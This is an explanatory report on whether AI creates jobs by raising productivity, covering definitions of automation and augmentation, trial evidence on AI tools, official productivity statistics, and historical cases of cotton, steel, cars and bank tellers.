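# Can AI create new jobs by making people more productive?

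## What does it mean to say that AI creates jobs?

Economists and technology executives disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment. Optimists expect AI to make people more productive, and the extra output and income to create more work than the machines take away, including new occupations in building, operating and checking AI systems. Pessimists expect AI to take over much of today's office work and then the new occupations too. Autor, Chin and colleagues recount in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026) that workers have feared for centuries that machines would leave them without work, and that economists have dismissed this fear since at least the 1890s.

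People disagree about whether AI creates jobs partly because they differ on facts and forecasts, and partly because the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

### The terms, in one law office

A hypothetical law office employs eight lawyers at $150,000 a year each and twelve paralegals, who do legal work under a lawyer's supervision, at $60,000 each.

A task is a unit of work, such as drafting a contract clause. A job is a set of tasks. A paralegal, for example, drafts clauses, searches documents, files papers with the court and calms worried clients. Labor demand is how much work employers want to buy at a given wage. A law office might want to employ twelve paralegals at $60,000 a year each. The wage bill is total pay, or the number of workers times the average wage. The labor share is the part of income or value added that goes to workers. If the office pays all its staff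 a total of $1.92 million a year and takes in $3.2 million after paying its outside suppliers, its labor share is 60 percent.

Automation means that a machine or program takes over a task that people did. For example, software can read ten thousand e-mails for a lawsuit so that paralegals don't have to. Augmentation means that a technology makes people better or faster at tasks they still do, as when a lawyer starts from an AI's suggested clause and finishes drafting it in ten minutes instead of an hour.

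"Augmentation" and "automation" describe what happens to a task, while "complement" and "substitute" describe what happens to demand for a group of workers. AI complements lawyers if its spread leads employers to want more of them, and it substitutes for paralegals if employers come to want fewer. A technology can augment workers without complementing them. If every lawyer drafts six times as fast and clients want no more contracts than before, the office needs fewer lawyers, even though a lawyer still drafts every clause. Automation can also raise demand for the workers who remain. If software reads the e-mails in a lawsuit, lawsuits cost less to bring, and the office may need more lawyers to argue them.

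### Some jobs, more jobs, more pay

Suppose a law office buys an AI system to review documents, then lays off five paralegals and hires two people to run the system and check its output. Gross job creation counts only the jobs added, so it is two. Net job creation is minus three, because it also subtracts the five jobs lost. The effect on total pay depends on what the new employees earn.

| Five paralegals leave, and the office hires | Gross jobs created | Net change in jobs | Change in wage bill |
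|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people at $90,000 | 2 | −3 | −$120,000 |
| 2 people at $160,000 | 2 | −3 | +$20,000 |
| 6 people at $45,000 | 6 | +1 | −$30,000 |

If the office hires two people at $90,000 each, AI has created jobs, but the office employs fewer people and has a smaller payroll. If it pays those two people $160,000 each, it still employs fewer people but has a larger payroll. If it hires six people at $45,000 each, it employs more people but has a smaller payroll. Counting only the new positions measures gross job creation, not the change in total employment or payroll.

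The same split appears in real trades. US travel agencies employ about half as many people as they did at the turn of the century, while the average agent's weekly earnings rose from 87 percent of the national average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Both figures appear in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). With half as many agents each earning about 14 percent more relative to the national average, the trade's total pay fell by roughly 40 percent relative to pay elsewhere. The firm counts this as a success because the displaced agents found other work. It infers this from the national employment rate, which has barely moved after adjusting for aging, but that rate doesn't measure what those agents went on to earn.

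Whether AI has created jobs can depend on whether we look at a firm, an occupation or a whole economy. A travel agency that uses AI may hire because it has taken clients from a competitor, in which case AI has moved jobs without adding any. The number of travel agents can also fall while the country employs as many people as before. "AI creates more jobs than it destroys" is normally a claim about a national economy, so evidence from a single firm can't confirm or refute it.

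### Where the jobs would come from

Optimists most often argue that AI creates jobs by making output cheaper. For example, AI lets each lawyer handle more contracts, the price of a contract falls, clients order more of them, and the office needs more people for the tasks that AI can't do. Whether this happens depends on how strongly clients respond to the lower price and on what the firm does with its gains. Staff economists write in *Generative AI* (2026), on the Bank of England's blog Bank Underground, that labor demand can rise if firms use the gains to expand production. In an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a choice between "doing the same thing with fewer people" and "doing more with the same number of people".

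Higher productivity can reduce employment if demand doesn't grow with it. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and keeps one employee to oversee them. Output per worker quadruples, but three jobs disappear because the kiosks don't lead customers to buy more groceries. The economist David Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. Demand for legal work probably lies somewhere between that and demand for groceries. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much.

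New tasks are another source of jobs. Somebody has to fit the AI system to the office's files, check its citations and answer for its mistakes, and nobody did that work before. Autor and his co-authors track such changes through "new work," their term for job titles that enter the US Census Bureau's list of occupations for the first time. "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" joined the list in 2000 and "Cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. New tasks are easy to underrate because data on them come late, so studies of AI and employment mostly cover existing occupations. Brookings, a Washington research institute, warned in a 2026 review that new occupations could still become a meaningful source of job growth.

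Spending on AI itself also creates jobs. Data centers need electricians, plumbers and people to run power plants and cooling systems. Unlike the other sources of jobs, this one doesn't require AI to make anybody more productive. If investors pay for a data center and its models turn out to be useless, the electricians will still have been paid, though the work would stop once the investors noticed. These jobs are therefore weak evidence that productivity creates work.

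Finally, people spend their higher incomes elsewhere. The law office's savings go to its clients if it cuts its fees and to its partners if it doesn't. They then have more money for restaurant meals, physiotherapy or a new kitchen, which creates more work for the people who provide them. According to Tawil, optimists and pessimists disagree here about where the money goes. Optimists expect households to spend it on services that people value because a human provides them. Pessimists expect AI companies and the firms that use AI to capture much of it and invest it in further automation.

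Economists use the term productivity effect for the rise in labor demand when cheaper production raises output and incomes, which includes both the extra contracts and the extra restaurant meals. The reinstatement effect is the rise in labor demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The displacement effect is the fall in labor demand when tasks pass from people to machines. Whether AI creates jobs on balance depends on the relative size of these effects.

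### The lump of labor, and what it leaves open

Optimists often accuse pessimists of assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so that every contract a machine drafts is taken from a lawyer and work runs out. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss called this the theory of the Lump of Labour and attacked its "utterly untenable supposition that a fixed amount of work exists". Schloss was right that the amount isn't fixed, but he didn't explain why. Autor and his co-authors, who quote him, reason that higher productivity raises people's purchasing power and that people's wants have no limit, so there is always something more for someone to do.

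That reasoning shows that people will always want more *output*. It doesn't show that they will need more human *labor* to get it. The missing step is the labor share. By definition,

wage bill = labor share × total income.

If the labor share stays constant, the wage bill grows as fast as income, and the optimists' conclusion follows. If the share falls, the wage bill grows more slowly than income, and a large enough fall makes it shrink. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, workers receive 60. Suppose AI raises income by 30 percent, to 130, and people spend all of it, so total spending grows too. But machines now do more of the tasks, and the labor share drops to 45 percent. Workers then receive 58.5, less than before. To keep receiving 60, they would need a labor share of a little over 46 percent.

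Economists long treated a constant labor share as close to a law of nature because it held for much of the twentieth century. Since the early 2000s, the share has fallen in many industrialized countries. It fell most in the United States, by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth of its previous level. Total US pay has still risen, because income has to grow only about 11 percent to make up for that fall, and US output has grown much more than that since 2000. But the fall is a warning that the labor share can change, and nobody can assume it will stay constant as AI spreads.

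Autor and his co-authors model the economy as a set of tasks. In their model, machines can lower demand for labor even if there is no limit on the amount of work to do, because they become the cheaper way to do some tasks. New tasks for people push labor's share of income back up. Rejecting the idea of a fixed amount of work therefore removes one bad argument for pessimism, but it doesn't show whether new tasks will arrive fast enough.

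A growing wage bill does not necessarily mean more jobs. The same total can pay many people modestly or a few people very well, as the law office did with its two hires at $160,000.

### What the public advocates and opponents claim

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power most of the AI boom, is the best-known optimist about AI and jobs. On television in August 2026, he said of chip plants and data centers that "hundreds of thousands of jobs are being created as we speak". He added, "Some jobs will be eliminated. Many new jobs will be created." Fore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*, takes him to mean that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. But his figure doesn't subtract the jobs that AI eliminates, and the jobs it counts come from spending on AI. Huang also made a productivity argument a few days later, in remarks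 that appear in IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). He said that AI will automate tasks while the purpose of each job remains, leaving workers "supercharged". Nvidia earns its money from the construction he praises, and in early August it committed up to $105 billion in support of a single OpenAI data center in Ohio.

Andreessen Horowitz goes further than Huang. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen has written that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and he thinks AI may bring record growth in both jobs and wages. The firm's essay cites history and accuses people who fear job losses of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. It argues that productivity gains should raise demand for labor because they make labor more valuable. The firm is more cautious in the footnotes, where it concedes that demand for some goods runs out (a household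 has little use for a third car) and calls spending on AI infrastructure arguably the only thing creating jobs outside health care "for now". The firm invests in technology companies, so a public backlash against them would hurt it.

Amodei makes the opposing case, although his company sells the technology he warns about. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his company's models. Critics called the warning hype, and predicting that a product can replace half of a firm's junior staff does also advertise the product.

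Amodei answers the lump-of-labor charge in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He grants that the amount of work is not fixed and gives the optimists' example of farming himself. While machines did 90 percent of a farmer's job, farmers did ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent and prospered; when machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factories and then to offices. But he argues that AI matches the general range of human mental abilities, so it "will also be good at the new jobs" that would ordinarily replace the old ones. He therefore expects the reinstatement effect to fail. If he is right, the history of farming gives little reason to expect that people displaced by AI will find new work.

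*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed in May 2026 that AI multiplies workers' output, then returned in June to the possibility of lasting job loss. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far and did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. The article's headline overstates their disagreement, because Amodei's five-year forecast runs to 2030 and he agrees that AI probably wasn't displacing many workers when he made it.

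Many economists decline to forecast the direction of AI's effect on jobs because they think it depends on which technologies companies choose to build. Autor has argued that AI could restore middle-class jobs "if used well", and he calls this "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, sorts new technologies into five kinds. In a law office, a labor-augmenting tool speeds up a lawyer's drafting, a capital-augmenting tool makes the existing software run better, and an automating tool reads e-mails on its own. An expertise-leveling tool lets a paralegal write contracts that once took a lawyer, which helps the paralegal but lowers what the lawyer can charge. The fifth kind creates new tasks that call for expertise nobody needed before, and the three economists regard it as the only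 kind that is unambiguously good for workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues don't expect the market to supply enough AI that creates work for people. They blame poorly aligned incentives for AI developers and the firms that buy from them, the industry's tendency to continue on its existing path, and an ideology that favors automation for its own sake. Their remedies include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. Andreessen would consider most of these unnecessary. He and the three economists all think AI could create a great deal of work, but they disagree about whether it will if governments leave it alone.

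## How much does AI raise productivity, and does it help workers or replace them?

The argument that AI creates jobs assumes that it makes people more productive. Economists began testing this assumption soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the cleanest tests, they give an AI tool to a random half of a group of workers and compare the two halves.

### The first trials

In the best-known early study, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and his colleagues followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Productivity rose by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). The agents also seem to have learned from the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On*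 (2026) reports that during outages, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang randomized access to ChatGPT among 453 college-educated professionals who wrote press releases, short reports and similar texts. The people with access took 40 percent less time, and graders scored their work 18 percent higher. In another early trial, programmers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, built a simple web server 56 percent faster than those without it.

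These tasks were short and suited the tools. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 percent less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it. Gains were also smaller in ordinary work. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and by more for less experienced developers.

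Newer trials outside software have had mixed results. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained most. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject. AI helped on average, but people who were bad at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant at the Chinese retailer Alibaba improved how support agents dealt with customers but did not help them solve more customers' problems.

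### When the tools slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it.

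METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers who would have worked without AI for more money.

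Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own judgment. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed rose more than value because people spend some of the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour, far faster than by hand, when the project didn't need one. For employment, value is the better measure, since customers pay for results. Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

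The largest estimates come from inside AI companies. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

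### More code, a little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved bundles of code changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. The number of new apps rose on four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

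Demirer and his co-authors explain the shrinking gain by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They summarize how poorly AI output can stand in for human effort in a number called the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 would mean that more of one easily makes up for less of the other. They estimate 0.25. A simplified version of their model shows what that implies:

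output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the code that AI helps produce and H is human review. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights of one half are illustrative. If A and H both equal 1, output is 1. If AI doubles the code and review stays the same, output rises to 1.21. With the same review, even unlimited code would raise output to at most 1.26. If the code only doubles, the firm has to double its review as well to double output, which means more work for reviewers if customers want the extra software.

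In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied whether better models help developers. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest coding model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus throughout. The share of Fable users' proposed changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

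This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a sample Hua checked, developers had approved 95 percent of the changes themselves. More than 90 percent of changes were already going through before Fable came out, so a better model could hardly raise that rate. Fable might have let people attempt harder work, which the measure doesn't capture. Hua's test also compares one strong model with another, so it doesn't measure what developers would lose without AI.

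### From one task to the whole economy

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a whole economy by multiplying three numbers: the share of work that AI speeds up, the fraction of time it saves on that work, and labor's share of costs. Suppose that over ten years AI speeds up tasks that make up 20 percent of all work and saves 25 percent of the time they take. That frees 5 percent of labor. If labor is 55 percent of costs, total costs fall by 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.55 = 2.75 percent. This is roughly the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital together. Over the decade, that adds a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

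Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He estimated that AI could do or assist with about 20 percent of work, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about a quarter of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. He assumed that AI would save 27 percent of the time spent on those tasks, the average from the early studies of writing and customer support.

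| | Share of work | Time saved | Labor's share of cost | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical example | 20% | 25% | 55% | 2.75% |
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% |
| Hypothetical heavy use | 50% | 50% | 55% | 13.75% |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other inputs into the same formula in 2024 and got about 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap to such differences in assumptions. Acemoglu's inputs are now dated. His profitability figure came from a study of image recognition, and the studies behind his time savings tested tools from early 2023 or before, when no agent could finish long tasks alone. The formula itself can overstate the gains because it ignores the bottlenecks that Demirer and his co-authors found, and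 understate them because it leaves out new products.

Forecasts by companies and banks also vary widely. According to BMO, a Canadian bank, Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in US labor productivity (output per hour) and 1.1 points to TFP growth. Labor productivity rises more because firms invest in more equipment as it becomes more profitable. Anthropic later lowered its labor productivity estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1 to 0.3 points, and BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in high numbers.

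### What the official figures show

US labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours worked stayed flat. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the bureau's first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was more than a percentage point lower. Over the full year, productivity grew 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of 2007–2019 but only slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Labor's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

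Few economists credit AI with much of the recent pickup in productivity. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve staff, write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small and that the recent rise probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries produced most of the gains. Industries that use more AI grew faster, but AI use explains little of the national change. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from the *Economist*, attributes part of the rise to tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from farming and construction. Output per hour is low in those industries, so losing those workers raised the average without making anybody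 more productive.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, is more generous. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports an interview in which he guessed that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's release, it amounts to about 0.14 points a year, close to the pace Acemoglu's forecast implies for output per hour. Furman expects further gains. He thinks most firms barely use AI, some have become less productive while they experiment, and perhaps 10 percent have worked out how to gain a lot from it.

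The clearest sign of AI's effect on productivity is in the information sector, which includes software. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the rest of the economy. Most of these assessments predate the strong third quarter, though one quarter wouldn't settle the question.

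### Counting automation and augmentation

Higher productivity can come with either more or fewer workers, so researchers also want to know whether people use AI to help with tasks or to take them over. Anthropic tries to measure this in its Economic Index, which analyzes how people use its model, Claude. According to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), a program sorts a sample of conversations into five patterns and then into two groups.

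Two patterns count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over the whole task ("translate this document"). In a "feedback loop," the user hands it over and then asks for changes ("make it more casual"). In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, users work through a task with Claude, ask it to check their own work, or ask it to explain something.

By this measure, people on the Claude website use AI slightly more for augmentation than for automation. Augmentation made up 53 percent of use in February 2026, up from 52 percent in November 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation was much more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software. Anthropic classed 77 percent of their use as automation in its September 2025 edition. That share had dropped sharply by February, as coding work moved into this traffic and a coding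 agent split each job into many small requests.

Whether AI use looks like automation depends as much on the product as on the task. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compares blog posts that people made in chats with posts they made in Claude Code, its tool for agents. The typical chat took 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt. As people move from chatbots to agents, more of the same work will therefore look like automation.

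These figures count conversations, not hours or money, and they cover one company's customers. About 30 percent of the 9,700 users in Anthropic's linked survey work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. Oddly, the people in the survey who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. They may be right, or they may just be enthusiastic about AI. The main limitation is that the labels describe the conversation, not the labor market. If a lawyer refines a contract with Claude over ten rounds, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if she used to give that draft to a paralegal.

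### One worker's assistant, another's replacement

Anthropic's own workforce shows how AI can help some workers while replacing others. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees now write more code, close more sales and process more contracts per person, while junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the company's hiring. Senior engineers with agents seem to do some of the work junior engineers would have done. The smaller share doesn't prove there are fewer junior jobs, since a growing company can still hire more juniors as their share falls. By August, employees' interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies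 that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. Trials of workers who were given AI miss this effect because they don't include the junior applicants who were never hired.

David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation can also raise or lower pay for the remaining work, depending on which tasks it takes over. If AI takes over a paralegal's filing and photocopying, the difficult part of the job remains, so fewer people can do it and those who can are paid more. If AI instead takes over the legal research and leaves the filing, many more people can do the job, so pay falls, but the office might employ more paralegals.

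In four decades of US data, Autor and Thompson found that wages rose and employment fell where automation removed an occupation's less expert tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed the expert ones. For example, accounting clerks' work became more specialized as computers took over routine bookkeeping, while inventory clerks' work became simpler. So AI may add jobs in an occupation while making its workers' skills less valuable, or the reverse. The early trials give a hint of which is more likely. If a chatbot brings novices close to the level of veterans, employers have less reason to pay extra for veterans.

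### Can anyone choose which kind of AI we get?

Brynjolfsson thinks that developers make this choice without noticing it. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that AI researchers have tried to imitate people since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. The better a machine imitates workers, the more easily it replaces them, and workers lose bargaining power. He also thinks imitation is too modest a goal. If someone had automated every task that people did in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of free pottery but no vaccines. Most of the gains since then came from doing new things.

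In *Building pro-worker AI*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They favor tax and antitrust measures, and also propose targeted investment in health care and education. Governments pay for much of both, so they could ask for tools that help nurses and teachers do more.

The tax argument is the most concrete. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2020 that the US taxed labor at more than 25 percent and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in software before tax. At rates of 25 and 5 percent, the firm pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software, so it automates the task even though the software uses more resources. Under equal rates it would keep the worker. But raising the tax on software is a blunt remedy, because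 it also raises the price of software that helps a lawyer draft documents, and a tax authority has no good way to tell that from a program that replaces a paralegal.

The economist Joshua Gans also wants technology that makes incomes more equal, but he doesn't think anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" is, including the three economists who set out to define it. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that millions of decisions by businesses shape a technology's effect on jobs, and that nobody in Washington can plan them. Even a single conversation with an AI is hard to classify as automation or augmentation, which supports both arguments.

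To subsidize approved kinds of AI, officials would have to predict which tools will help workers, and the record of the past three years suggests that they would often be wrong. But they could tax labor and software at the same rate without predicting anything, and the current tax code already favors one of them.

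## When does higher productivity raise employment in an occupation?

A tool that makes workers in an occupation more productive adds jobs there only if customers buy enough more of what those workers produce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen works out how much more they must buy.

### The break-even point

Suppose a law office does nothing but prepare wills, paralegals' pay is its only cost, and competition makes it pass every saving on to clients. Then

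price = wage / productivity

employment = wills sold / productivity

where productivity is the number of wills each paralegal prepares in a year. If productivity rises by 1 percent and wages stay the same, the price falls by about 1 percent. Sales then rise by a percentage equal to the price elasticity of demand. But each will now takes about 1 percent less work, so

change in employment ≈ (elasticity − 1) percent.

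The office needs more paralegals if the elasticity is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1. For large gains the percentages compound, so if AI raises productivity by 50 percent, employment changes by a factor of 1.5^(elasticity − 1). Employment falls by about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, stays the same at 1, and rises by about 22 percent at 1.5.

Few firms have only one cost. The office also pays rent, court fees and the lawyers who check the wills. Let s be the paralegals' share of total cost, and suppose each will needs a fixed amount of everything else. A 1 percent gain in the paralegals' productivity then lowers the price by only s percent, so

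change in employment ≈ (s × elasticity − 1) percent.

If paralegals account for half the cost of a will, the break-even elasticity is 2 for a small productivity gain and about 2.2 for a 50 percent gain. With a 50 percent gain, a will that cost $100 now costs $83.33, because the paralegals' share falls from $50 to $33.33 and the other costs stay at $50. To keep all its paralegals, the office has to sell 50 percent more wills at a price only 17 percent lower.

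| Price elasticity of demand | Change in employment after a 50% productivity gain, paralegals the only cost | The same, paralegals half of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −18% | −27% |
| 1 | 0% | −20% |
| 1.5 | +22% | −12% |
| 2.5 | +84% | +5% |

This condition is hard for a single occupation to meet, because its pay is often a small part of the price the customer pays. If paralegals' pay is a fifth of the cost of a will and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, a 1 percent rise in their productivity cuts their employment by 0.7 percent. Employment of the lawyers who check the wills rises by 0.3 percent, because clients order more wills and each one still takes the same amount of a lawyer's time. AI that speeds up one occupation can therefore create jobs mainly in another.

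The office may also keep the savings as profit. If it doesn't lower its price, clients order no more wills than before, and a 50 percent productivity gain eliminates a third of the paralegal jobs regardless of the elasticity. If it passes on half of the savings, and paralegals are its only cost, the price falls by 17 percent and the last column of the table applies. AI can also raise sales without a lower price if it improves the product or speeds up delivery.

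Optimists often call cases where higher productivity raises employment the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using coal more efficiently increased total coal use. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies the idea to occupations and adds that employment rises only if the technology is a poor substitute for the worker's skills. For example, if software can prepare an entire will by itself, paralegals gain no work even if clients order ten times as many wills.

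Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Bessen looked at the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. Other occupations disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because a different technology made the occupation obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

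When a machine takes over only part of a job, the worker can become more productive at the rest. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model by Gans and his fellow economist Avi Goldfarb. The model multiplies the quality of each task in a job, so doing one badly lowers the value of the others. Take a worker who spends two hours on each of four tasks. If a machine takes over one, she has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other three and does each a third better. The combined quality of those three rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4, so total output rises even if the machine does its task only half as well as she did.

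But employers gain most from automating the last task a person still does, since they can then stop paying the wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mainly driving, than about management consultants, who combine research, analysis, presentations and looking after clients.

### Cotton, steel and cars

American cotton mills, steelworks and car factories hired more workers for decades as machines made each worker more productive, then shed workers while productivity kept rising. In cotton, output per worker rose almost thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more people. In 1958 the US industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth still employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011 the number had fallen to 16,000 in cloth and 100,000 in steel.

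Bessen explains both halves of this history by the changing elasticity of demand:

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for the uses they valued most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price fell, they bought it for many more uses, including curtains. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales only a little.

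A simple version of Bessen's model shows how the same steady progress can first create jobs and then destroy them. Suppose the elasticity of demand falls in proportion to the price, as it does if the values people place on different uses follow an exponential distribution. Suppose also that labor is the only cost and the elasticity starts at 2. When productivity doubles, the price halves, the elasticity falls to 1, and employment peaks at 36 percent above its starting level. Employment is only 12 percent above its starting level when productivity has quadrupled, and 28 percent below it when productivity has risen eightfold.

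Bessen's full model matches the history closely, except during the Great Depression, in wartime car plants and after imports took much of the market. But he calls his elasticities very rough. He also fitted a type of demand curve on which elasticity always falls as the price falls, so the close fit can't show that this happens in every market. A new product can open up new uses and raise the elasticity again.

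In a longer draft of *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) tested the model's prediction that computers would eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere if demand for factory goods was closer to satisfied than demand for services. Between 1984 and 2007, manufacturing industries that used more computers lost jobs, while other industries that used more computers gained a few. This is some reason for optimism about AI, since most of the work it speeds up is in services. But in 2019, when AI failed at many office tasks that it now does well, Bessen limited his forecast for AI to the next ten or twenty years, partly because cheap services could satisfy demand as cheap cloth did. He also thought AI might eventually replace whole occupations.

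### Cash machines and bank tellers

The automated teller machine (ATM) is the best-known example of a machine that did not destroy the job it automated. A Chemical Bank branch on Long Island installed the first one in the United States in 1969, according to Conversable Economist (2015), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor. Banks had a strong reason to buy more, because a withdrawal or deposit cost them 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Between 1985 and 2002, the number of ATMs grew from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 (Econlife, 2015).

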